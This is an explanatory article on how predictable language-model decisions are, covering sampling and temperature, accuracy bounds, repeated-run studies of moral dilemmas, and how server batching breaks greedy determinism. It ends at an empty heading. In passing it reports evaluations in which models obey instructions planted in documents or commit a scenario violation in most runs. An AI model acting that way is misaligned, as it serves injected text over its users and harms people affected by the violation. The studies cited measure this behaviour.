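# How far a language model's individual decisions can be forecast: sampling, inference nondeterminism and diverging agent runs

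## How does a language model reach a decision, and what would it mean to forecast one?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and adds one token at a time until its reply is complete. Businesses and researchers now use these models for work on customer requests, software and data, where they care less about the wording of a reply than about some choice it contains, such as whether the model complies with a request, which of two options it picks, or whether it calls an outside program. Any feature of the output that an observer singles out in this way counts as a decision. A model can decide differently when given the same prompt (the text it starts from) a second time, which makes its decisions harder to forecast than the output of ordinary software.

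### From scores to a token

A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens long. At each step the network computes a score for every entry in it, and the scores depend on all the text so far. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy case from customer support. They shrink the vocabulary to four entries, each standing for an action. After a message about a refund, looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores $z$ into probabilities $p$ that sum to one:

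$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is a number that whoever runs the model can usually set. It changes how strongly the probabilities favour the highest-scoring token, but doesn't change the scores themselves.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

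Separate software, called the sampler, then draws one token. It lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1 and generates a random number in that interval. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 selects the order lookup, and one from there to 0.839 selects escalation to a human. A draw of 0.70 therefore sends the customer to a human, although the network scored that action well below the lookup. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the randomness is not inside an ordinary network, which computes the same scores whenever the input and the arithmetic are the same.

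Lowering the temperature makes the top token more likely, but every other token keeps some positive probability, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) counts as a drawback of the method. In the toy case at temperature 0.5, the model still denies the refund a little less than once in a thousand draws. Many systems therefore also limit the draw to the few most probable tokens.

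Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. People call it temperature zero because it is the limit of the formula as the temperature falls towards zero, although software has to handle it as a special case to avoid dividing by zero. Choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable reply.

Sampling is random only in a qualified sense, because it uses numbers from a pseudo-random generator. This deterministic algorithm yields the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, known as the seed. Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model produce the same text if they share weights, prompt, software and generator state, and their arithmetic agrees exactly. The copies compute the same probabilities and draw the same first token, so they face the same text at the next step, where the argument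 applies again. Commercial services often fail to meet the condition about arithmetic.

The model adds the drawn token to the context and repeats the computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible continuations of just 20 tokens. A forecaster of decisions can ignore most of that variety, since a vast number of those texts might amount to the same refusal. But a decision can stay open through many repetitions. Reasoning models write out a long passage of working before they answer, and every token of it is another draw that can change the answer.

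### When the model acts

An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory. The program executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message without a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

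A run, or trajectory, is the complete sequence of model outputs and environment responses, from the starting prompt to the end. The prefix is the part that already exists when someone makes a forecast. In Codex, each prompt normally begins with the previous one, unaltered, so the model conditions on everything that has happened so far. But when the text grows too large, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute.

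*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a pair of runs that shows how hard it can be to pin down what counts as "the decision". An agent built on the open model Qwen3-32B was given a reported issue in Django, a web framework, and had to add a method to a class that splits long lists into pages. Both runs used greedy decoding, and their first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code." The first run then searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

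A forecaster would have had almost no chance of predicting the exact text of either run. The next action seems easier to predict, but that depends on how specific the forecast is. Both runs began by calling the same tool to run a text search, but they searched different paths and ended with opposite outcomes. A forecast that the model would start by searching would have been right for both runs, while any single forecast of the search path or the outcome could have been right for at most one.

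Anyone who foresees the full text of a run also foresees every action in it, so an action is never harder to forecast than the text that contains it. But the next action can be harder or easier to forecast than the final outcome. On an easy task, an agent might start in any of ten places and succeed from all of them, which makes the outcome easier to forecast. On a hard task, every run might open with the same search and then attempt different repairs, which can make the first action easier to forecast. The Django pair doesn't show how much the opening search mattered, because the failing run found the correct file and went wrong when it edited it. Only many fresh runs from each opening would show whether the narrow search lowered the chance of success or merely preceded a failure that could have happened anyway.

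Runs like these differ for three reasons. Sampling draws tokens at random whenever the temperature is above zero. Inference nondeterminism shifts the scores slightly because the load on a server affects how it carries out the arithmetic for each request, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. The third reason is divergence along a run, in which one differing token leads to a different command, a different result and a different context for everything that follows. Sampling or arithmetic can start this divergence, and so can events outside the model, such as a web page changing or a tool timing out.

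### Three forecasters

A forecaster may have only the prompt and some experience of how the model handled similar ones. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, measured how often the same prompt leads to different decisions. They ran four open-weight reasoning models on six sets of prompts, ten times per prompt at temperature 1. Each prompt posed a two-way choice, such as whether to comply or refuse, or whether to obey or ignore an instruction planted in a document. Depending on the model and the set, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes. If anything, these figures understate how many prompts can produce both, since a prompt that the model refuses 5% of the time would still give ten identical results about 60% of the time.

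A forecaster with access to the network can read its activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to the scores, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise some property in them. Kortukov and colleagues cut the models' responses off after each sentence, ran ten continuations from every cut, and trained probes to estimate how often the behaviour would follow. The probes identified the likelier of the two behaviours with 64% to 91% accuracy, which is not the share of individual decisions they would have predicted correctly. If a probe correctly identifies refusal as likelier, at 60%, four in ten runs will still end in compliance. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examines whether a model has already encoded the decision to use a tool before its visible reasoning begins.

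The remaining option is to ask the model what it would do. Its reply, called a self-report, is easy to get and requires no special access. But the reply is sampled in a separate run, so it can vary each time the model is asked, and the computation that produces "I would refuse" may not resemble the one that produces a refusal.

Before the model has produced any token, its activations follow from the prompt and the weights. A forecaster who reads them therefore learns nothing that someone with the prompt and complete knowledge of the model could not, in principle, work out, though reading them saves a great deal of work. Once the run is under way, the prefix also records the results of random draws, which nobody could have worked out from the prompt. In one case from Kortukov and colleagues, a response that opened "Okay, so I need to" went on to comply in 70% of continuations, and one that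 opened "Alright, so I need to" in 40%. Each figure rests on only ten continuations, so the gap could easily be chance, but it illustrates the kind of information a prefix can reveal.

### The error that remains

Suppose those two figures are accurate and every response starts in one of these two ways, equally often. A perfect forecaster who sees only the prompt knows that the model complies 55% of the time, so they bet on compliance and are wrong in 45% of cases. A perfect forecaster who also sees the opening words bets on compliance after "Okay" and on refusal after "Alright", and is wrong in 35% of cases. Both make the best possible bet, and their error rates differ only because the second forecaster has more information.

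The predictability floor is the lowest error any forecaster could achieve with a stated set of information. It is only meaningful relative to that information, because the floor depends on what the forecaster knows and controls. For a model's reply to a fixed prompt, the floor would in principle be zero for someone who had the weights and the random seed and could control the arithmetic exactly.

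The idea comes from statistics, where Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, separate uncertainty due to chance (aleatoric) from uncertainty due to ignorance (epistemic). Their examples are how a coin will land and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A person might be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can settle only the second. They add that the distinction depends on the setting, since two groups of cases that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when someone adds another. The opening words of a response are a small-scale example of such an added measurement, because they help a forecaster tell which decision will follow.

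Actual forecasters do worse than the floor, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two reasons. A forecaster may be of a type that can't represent the true relation between its inputs and the outcome, or it may be able to represent that relation but have had too little data to learn it. Kortukov and colleagues used linear probes trained on 100 prompts per set. Either reason could apply to these probes, so their accuracy doesn't establish where the floor lies.

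*Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, points out that some researchers call an error irreducible when the best predictor within a chosen class cannot remove it, while others reserve the term for error that no class of predictor could remove. Under the first definition, errors caused by a linear probe's limitations would count as part of the model's unpredictability. The predictability floor uses the second definition, so it excludes any error that a better forecaster could remove using the same information.

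### One decision or a rate

We can forecast what a language model will do in a particular run, or we can forecast a rate, the share of runs in which it makes a given decision under stated conditions. Knowing the rate may not be enough to predict a single run, just as a weather forecaster can be quite sure that the chance of rain tomorrow is 50% without knowing whether it will rain. The conditions have to be stated because the rate can change with them. In the refund example, the model looks up the order in 87% of draws at temperature 0.5 and in 45% at temperature 2.

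In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) gave a trained forecaster one finished run of a reasoning model and had it estimate the probability that another run on the same prompt would reach the same answer. Two runs agreed if their final answers matched, whatever the wording. To get the true rates of agreement, they ran each prompt ten times and compared the answers.

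Forecasts of a rate have no minimum error due to chance, unlike forecasts of a single decision. With the prompt and settings fixed, the rate at which a model makes a given decision is a definite number, and a forecaster who understood the model completely could state it exactly. Checking the forecast is harder because the measured rate varies by chance. If the true rate is 70%, ten runs will show six or fewer occurrences about a third of the time.

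A model's disposition is its pattern of rates across many situations, such as a tendency to give way when users push back. Dispositions with the same average rate can differ greatly in how well individual decisions can be forecast. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of giving way in every conversation, whatever the user says, while another always gives way to users who claim expertise and never to anyone else. If half the users claim expertise, both models give way 50% of the time on average. Even the best forecaster who sees the prompt can do no better than chance on any single conversation with the first model, but can be right every time about the second.

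## How accurate can a forecast of one sampled decision be?

If a forecaster knows everything about a model except how the random draws will fall, how often they can be right depends only on the probabilities of the options. Suppose these are $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and the forecaster names option $i$ with probability $q_i$. The guess can't depend on the draw, so it is right with probability

$$\sum_i p_i q_i \;\le\; \max_i p_i \sum_i q_i \;=\; \max_i p_i .$$

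Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) give this proof in *Predictability of Complex Systems* and add that always predicting the most likely option reaches the accuracy limit exactly. The limit for one decision is therefore the probability of its most likely option.

A forecaster does best by always naming the likelier option. If a model picks one of two options 73% of the time, a forecaster who always names that option is right 73% of the time. One who names it at random in 73% of cases is right only 61% of the time ($0.73^2 + 0.27^2$). A second copy of the model, run on the same prompt with fresh random numbers, is also right only 61% of the time, even though it simulates the first copy perfectly.

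### Forecasts that state a probability

A forecaster can also give a probability instead of naming an option. For a yes/no decision, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the true probability of yes is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 \;=\; p(1-p) + (q-p)^2 .$$

The second term is zero when $q = p$, so the lowest expected score is $p(1-p)$. Log loss, the other common measure, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Its expected value is also lowest when $q = p$, where it equals the entropy of the distribution over options, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits.

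Take two options whose scores differ by 1. The softmax formula gives the likelier one a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1/T})$.

| Temperature | Accuracy ceiling | Lowest error rate | Lowest Brier score | Lowest log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact arithmetic) | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.105 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.197 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 0.235 | 0.96 |

The top row needs exact arithmetic because greedy decoding can turn a tiny numerical difference into a different choice. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a model completing a recipe with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. If doing some additions in a different order swaps those two numbers, greedy decoding picks "butter" instead. At temperature 1 the same swap hardly matters, because the model still samples each word about half the time.

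Under both scores, the best forecast of a single case is its true probability given what the forecaster knows, even though the model will pick only one option. Overconfidence makes both expected scores worse. If the true probability is 73%, someone who says 99% can expect a Brier score of 0.264 and a log loss of 1.8 bits, both worse than if they had said 50%.

Forecasts of this kind are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases where the forecaster says 73%, the event happens in 73%. The best forecast is calibrated and also uses all the available information that bears on the decision. For the model that gives way only to the half of its users who claim expertise, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, while one who read the prompt could score zero.

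### Many texts, one decision

Since many different texts can express one decision, its probability is the sum over all of them:

$$P(d \mid x) \;=\; \sum_{s \,\text{ expressing }\, d} P(s \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $s$ a possible reply. If a thousand differently worded refusals each have a probability of 0.099%, a forecaster has about one chance in a thousand of naming the exact text and a 99% chance of being right that the model will refuse.

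Adding up the probabilities of all the texts that express the same decision can also change which decision is most likely. Suppose a stock refusal has a probability of 10%, while thousands of compliant replies share the other 90% and none of them exceeds 1%. The refusal is the most likely single text, even though the model has a 90% chance of complying. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) identified this problem in multiple-choice tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Strings such as "computer" and "PC" split the probability of one concept, so a correct answer can score lower than a wrong one that has fewer synonyms.

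Nobody can list every possible reply, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) drew repeated answers to each scenario, mapped each answer to an action and counted the answers for each action. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses the same method with 60 samples per scenario, ten for each combination of three ways of asking the question and two orders of listing the actions. Matching rules sort the replies into the first action, the second action, a refusal or an invalid answer, and a second language model handles replies that the rules can't place.

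Both works then average over the ways of asking, which changes what the resulting probability means. If a model always chose the first action under one wording and never under another, averaging the two would give 50%, but a forecaster who saw the wording could be right every time. Wording matters in practice. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) tested eight models at temperature zero on forced choices between competing values, with five variants of each dilemma. Depending on the model, only 57% to 69% of dilemmas got the same choice in all five variants.

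### What repeated runs reveal about the ceiling

Anyone who can run a model twice on the same prompt can learn something about its accuracy ceiling without seeing any probabilities. Let $a$ be the probability that two independent runs reach the same decision. Both runs pick option $i$ with probability $p_i^2$, so $a = \sum_i p_i^2$. The ceiling can't be lower than this, because

$$\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i p_i \sum_i p_i \;=\; \max_i p_i .$$

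It can't exceed $\sqrt{a}$ either, since $(\max_i p_i)^2$ is itself one of the terms in the sum and the other terms are never negative. So

$$a \;\le\; \max_i p_i \;\le\; \sqrt{a}.$$

With only two options, $a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so the larger probability is exactly $\left(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\right)/2$ for a single prompt. For a set of prompts, applying this formula to the average agreement gives an upper bound on the average ceiling, because the formula is concave. The square-root bound also holds for averages for the same reason.

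Suppose two runs agree 80% of the time on average across a set of yes/no prompts. The best possible forecaster's accuracy then lies between 80% and 89%. If the model is certain on 60% of the prompts and gives each answer half the time on the rest, the best forecaster is right 80% of the time. If the model instead favors one answer with probability 88.7% on every prompt, the best forecaster is right 88.7% of the time. Agreement between two runs can't distinguish these cases, though more runs per prompt would. The agreement rate $a$ does determine the lowest possible Brier score, which is $(1-a)/2$, or 0.1 in both cases.

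Running each prompt several times and taking the share of the most frequent decision as the ceiling makes the model look more predictable than it is, because the most frequent option is chosen after seeing the results. A fair coin tossed ten times shows its more frequent side in 62% of tosses on average, and a coin tossed three times in 75%. Counting how many pairs of runs agree avoids this bias, so it is safer when there are only a few runs per prompt.

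### Variation between situations and within them

Models differ in how much of their behaviour depends on the situation and how much on the draw. A standard identity, the law of total variance, separates the two. Let $p_x$ be the probability of yes in situation $x$, and $\bar p$ its average over situations. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) \;=\; \operatorname{Var}(p_x) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\left[p_x(1-p_x)\right].$$

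The left side is the lowest expected Brier score for a forecaster who knows only the overall rate. The first term on the right is how much learning the situation can lower this score, and the second is the error that remains. The whole 0.25 is in the second term for a model that gives way at random half the time, and in the first term for the model that gives way only to self-declared experts.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the identity to test scores, calling the part between questions data noise and the part within a question prediction noise. Wang treats data noise as irreducible because the goal is to estimate a model's general ability from a limited set of questions, and averaging over repeated answers removes only prediction noise. For someone forecasting one decision, prediction noise is the irreducible part, because the decision is drawn only once and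 can't be averaged. They can reduce their uncertainty from data noise by reading the question.

Wang found that prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to the same question, typically exceeds data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. These figures are for differences between two models that answered the same questions, so questions that are hard for both models largely cancel out. A single model's success may depend much more on the question than these ratios suggest.

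The same split explains why even a perfect forecaster can look mediocre when researchers compare forecasts with measured rates. If they run each situation $n$ times, the measured rate is the true one plus sampling error, and the highest correlation that a perfect forecaster can expect is

$$r_{\max} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_x)}{\operatorname{Var}(p_x) + \mathbb{E}\left[p_x(1-p_x)\right]/n}} .$$

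The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect forecast of the true rates would have with the measured rates. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the ceiling is 0.58 with one run per situation, 0.91 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be close to the ceiling for single decisions but far below it for rates from a hundred runs. The accuracy ceiling for single decisions stays at 75% however many runs are made, because extra runs only improve the measurement of the rates. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) uses noise ceilings to judge how well models predict their own behaviour.

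### Fano's inequality

Sometimes a researcher knows only the entropy of a decision, without the probabilities behind it. Fano's inequality turns that entropy into a limit on accuracy. Let $\Pi$ be the probability of the likeliest of $N$ options. For a given $\Pi$, the entropy is highest when the remaining options share the rest equally, so the actual entropy $S$ satisfies

$$S \;\le\; -\Pi \log_2 \Pi - (1-\Pi)\log_2(1-\Pi) + (1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1).$$

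The right side falls as $\Pi$ rises, so a high entropy rules out a high $\Pi$. Setting the two sides equal and solving for $\Pi$ gives the highest accuracy compatible with that entropy. This limit is exact when there are two options and usually higher than the true ceiling when there are more. In the refund example at temperature 1, the four actions have an entropy of 1.39 bits, so Fano's inequality gives a limit of 69%. The true ceiling is 64%, the probability of the most likely action, looking up the order.

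The method became well known through research on human movement. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song et al., 2010) estimated the entropy of 45,000 people's hourly movements from three months of phone records, using the nearest mobile tower as each person's location. If a typical user had moved at random among the places they visited, each hour would have added about six bits of uncertainty, equivalent to 64 equally likely locations. The estimate from their actual movements was 0.8 bits, or fewer than two locations. From this entropy, Fano's inequality gives a maximum forecast accuracy of about 93% for most users, including those who regularly travelled long distances.

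The 93% applies to a forecaster who knows the order and timing of a person's past movements. When Song et al. used only how often each person visited each place, the ceilings varied widely between people, with the most common value around 30%. They also tried a simple rule that names the place where the person is most often found at that hour of the week, and it was right about 70% of the time. Fano's inequality gives only an upper limit, so the 93% figure doesn't show that any method could be that accurate.

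Critics have questioned the estimate on two grounds. Song et al. calculated entropy from how well each person's location record could be compressed. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) objects that such estimates converge slowly and usually come out too high, which makes the ceiling too low. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) argues that Fano's inequality is meant for a source whose probability distribution is known, and nobody knows the distribution behind a person's movements. Song et al. also had to extrapolate because the typical user's location was missing for about 70% of hours.

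These problems are much less serious for language models because researchers can run a model from the same prompt as often as they like, whereas they can't return a person to the same situation with no memory of the first attempt. Counting the model's decisions across runs estimates their probabilities directly, without calculating entropy. Researchers who do use Fano's inequality need the entropy of the decision itself. The entropy of the full text is at least as high and usually much higher, so using it would make a predictable decision look unpredictable.

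### How much variety does post-training leave?

An AI assistant starts as a base model, a language model trained only to continue text. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies and on judgements of which replies people prefer. This stage, called post-training, sharply narrows what the model is likely to write.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effect with a quantity they call the branching factor. They take the entropy of a model's output, average it over the $N$ tokens and convert it back into an equivalent number of equally likely choices:

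$$B \;=\; \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy in natural units and $Y_{1:N}$ the output. A branching factor of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain about its next token as someone rolling a fair four-sided die. Yang and colleagues sampled 50 outputs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models at temperature 1, excluding the least probable tokens. Post-training lowered the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of the output the drop could be as large as from 12 to 1.2.

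A branching factor of 1.2 would allow highly accurate forecasts if the opening token settled the decision. For a choice between two options, entropy equivalent to 1.2 equally likely choices puts the likelier option at about 96%. But if the decision depends on a 100-token reply with the same branching factor, the reply has as much entropy as a choice among some 80 million equally likely texts. The branching factor doesn't show whether those texts all lead to the same decision.

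Yang and colleagues also have data showing how loosely the two are connected. They had six models answer science and mathematics questions at temperature 0.6 and measured how much accuracy varied when they sampled one answer per question.

| Model | Branching factor | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 1.23 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 16.4 |
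| Llama-3-70B (base) | 1.31 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 1.23 | 27.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1.35 | 36.4 |

They conclude that the branching factor is a strong predictor of this variation. It correctly ranks models of the same size by how much they vary. But the smaller of the two reasoning models varies almost twice as much as the larger, even though their branching factors are the same. The branching factor is an average over all tokens, so the few that settle the answer get no extra weight.

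Post-trained models also tend to be less sensitive to sampling settings than base models. When Yang and colleagues moved from their most conservative settings to full sampling at temperature 1, accuracy fell by a relative 3% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 19% for its base model. But the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also post-trained, lost 20%.

The branching factor usually declines as an output gets longer. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens. In both base and post-trained models, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued. They attribute the decline to the model's conditioning on its own earlier text. In a one-step imitation of an agent's task, the branching factor was higher after a message that upset part of the plan than after one saying that everything was going as expected. The difference was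 smaller in heavily post-trained models. An agent's decision may therefore be harder to forecast just after a surprise, although this experiment measured the variety of tokens, not actions.

Post-training may also make the content of answers more consistent. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), models wrote ten long answers to each question at temperature 0.9, and the values expressed in those answers agreed more closely after post-training. Agreement was higher for everyday dilemmas than for questions of public opinion.

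### Repeated choices on the same dilemma

Moral dilemmas are a useful test because many have no agreed answer that training could have fixed. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 dilemmas to five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered every dilemma three times with reasoning on and three times with it off or at a minimum. Depending on the model and mode, the three yes/no verdicts were not all the same on 0 to 7 of the 100 dilemmas.

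These results are enough to estimate the ceiling on forecast accuracy. Three runs of a yes/no decision do not all agree with probability $3p(1-p)$. In the most variable case, the verdict varied on 7 of 100 scenarios, so the average of $p(1-p)$ is about 0.023 and two runs would agree about 95% of the time. By the bounds above, the best forecaster of these verdicts would be right 95% to 98% of the time, though a count as small as seven makes this estimate uncertain. The models were much less consistent in naming the ethical theory behind their verdict. The theory they named varied on 4 to 22 scenarios, but it had six possible values and could change while the verdict stayed the same.

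With reasoning off or at a minimum, the five models disagreed on 21 of the scenarios, but each model was mostly consistent with itself. A forecaster who knows which model will answer can therefore do well even on questions where the models disagree.

Madur's figures look very different from those of Kortukov and colleagues, who found both outcomes on 23% to 88% of prompts. Part of the gap comes from the number of runs. If a model picks the less likely option 10% of the time, both options will appear in 27% of sets of three runs and 65% of sets of ten. Three of Madur's five models also ran at temperature zero, while Kortukov and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and used different models and prompts. Neither set of figures is a general estimate of how predictable language models are.

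Other studies of repeated choices mostly found consistent answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports low entropy over six repeated answers for most of its four models, with OpenAI's o3 the most variable. Entropy estimated from so few answers tends to be too low. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models chose between two patients ten times at each of three temperatures, and the preferred patient stayed the same in most cases. The maximum forecast accuracy could still fall as temperature rises, as in the two-option example above, where the favourite stays the same at every temperature but its probability drops from 88% to 62%.

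*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 19 model configurations on similar dilemmas, with ten fresh sessions per condition. Individual models often gave the same response in more than half of their sessions. When asked whether a scarce treatment should go to one patient, to the other or to one selected at random, the models tended to favour random selection. A forecaster could therefore predict quite well that a model would favour it.

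Averages over many dilemmas can hide how much single situations differ. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested seven models on one scenario in which they could either refuse or commit a violation, with 300 runs at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature, so a forecast of refusal would almost never have been wrong. Mistral Small committed the violation in 59% to 76% of runs, depending on the temperature, so even the best forecaster would have been wrong about 24% to 41% of them. For DeepSeek and Qwen models, raising the temperature made violations roughly ten or more times as common, so a forecaster would have needed to know the temperature as well as the model.

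Mistral's figures include the runs at temperature zero. If all 300 requests were identical and the arithmetic was exact, greedy decoding would have produced either 300 violations or none.

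## Why do identical requests get different answers at temperature zero?

A model on a shared server often gives different replies to the same prompt, even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. The prompt and the weights stay the same, but the token scores differ very slightly between runs, and occasionally the difference is large enough to change which token scores highest.

### Why the order of a sum matters

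Computers do this arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. The exponent lets one format hold both very large and very small values, but the limit on digits means that almost every addition requires rounding. In a decimal example from Thinking Machines with three significant digits, the exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which rounds to 1250.

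Because of the rounding, the result can depend on which numbers the computer adds first. Take 0.1, $10^{20}$ and $-10^{20}$:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1 .$$

Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the result. For example, a computer using ordinary 64-bit numbers evaluates $(10^{20} + 0.1) - 10^{20}$ as 0. Writing out $10^{20} + 0.1$ exactly takes 22 digits, and a 64-bit number holds about 16, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. The computer evaluates $(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 0.1$ as 0.1, because the two large numbers cancel first. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times, added them up after each shuffle, and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

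A language model computes its scores through many long sums of this kind. Models also commonly run in 16-bit formats, which round much more coarsely than the 64-bit numbers in the example. BF16, one of the most widely used, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

### How other people's requests change the order

Rounding explains how two results can differ, but not why a machine would add the same numbers in a different order the second time. The older explanation is parallelism. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a sum among many cores, and if each core adds its share to a running total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which core finishes first. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give this explanation for the differences they measured in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*.

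Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for the forward pass, the computation that turns a text into scores. Some GPU routines add numbers in the order they arrive, but a language model's forward pass normally uses none of them. There are usually enough separate sums for each core to compute whole ones, so no sum has to be split between cores. When the software has to split a sum, it can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that repeated greedy runs matched to the last bit as long as the set-up stayed the same.

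The batch size does change. A server processes many users' requests together to make better use of the GPU, and the number in each batch rises and falls with traffic. Each core can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but this would leave cores idle when the batch is small, so the software then splits each sum among several cores and adds their partial results. This groups the numbers differently, which changes the rounding. For matrix multiplication, the software may also switch to another hardware instruction that adds numbers in a different order.

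In one demonstration, Thinking Machines multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The result for that row changed, even though mathematically it doesn't depend on the other 2,047.

The attention step, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, also depends on how the server divides up a text. Suppose the software works through tokens in blocks of 32. It needs four blocks to process 128 tokens all at once. If it already has 80 of them in memory and handles the other 48 separately, it needs five blocks, three for the 80 and two for the 48, so it groups the same tokens differently when it computes the sums.

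Software is batch-invariant if its result for one request doesn't depend on how many others it processes at the same time. Most inference software lacks this property, and Thinking Machines considers varying load, which changes the batch size, the main reason why nearly all language-model services give inconsistent results. Other users' requests affect a reply only through the size of the batch, so none of their text leaks into it. The problem isn't specific to GPUs. In a sense the server is still deterministic, because the same requests grouped in the same way would produce the same replies, but users see only their own request and can get different replies to it.

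For a forecaster, the load plays the part that the random draws play in sampling. Let $b$ stand for everything about the load that affects the arithmetic while the model writes its reply. With greedy decoding, the decision is a fixed function $g(x, b)$ of the prompt and the load, so its probability is

$$P(d \mid x) \;=\; \sum_b P(b)\,\mathbf{1}[\,g(x,b) = d\,],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if load $b$ leads to decision $d$ and 0 otherwise. Someone who doesn't know $b$ can do no better than name the most likely decision. But $P(b)$ describes the server's traffic, not the model, so a rate measured on a quiet server at night may not hold on a busy afternoon.

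### A thousand replies to one prompt

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, using greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

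A forecast of a reply's exact text could have been right at most 7.8% of the time, whereas a forecast that the next phrase would be "Queens, New York" would have been right 99.2% of the time. A forecast that the model would place Feynman's birth in New York City, which is specific enough for many purposes, would have been right for every reply, because Queens is part of the city.

Most of the variety arose after this first split. The eight "New York City" replies produced at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 over their remaining 900 or so tokens. Once two replies differ, the model is continuing two different texts, so the scores it gives to possible next tokens differ by more than rounding.

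These figures come from one prompt on one server, and different traffic could have produced a different split. But the cause is clear, because all 1,000 replies were identical when the company switched to batch-invariant kernels (kernels are the routines that carry out the arithmetic on the GPU).

### Long reasoning makes the problem worse

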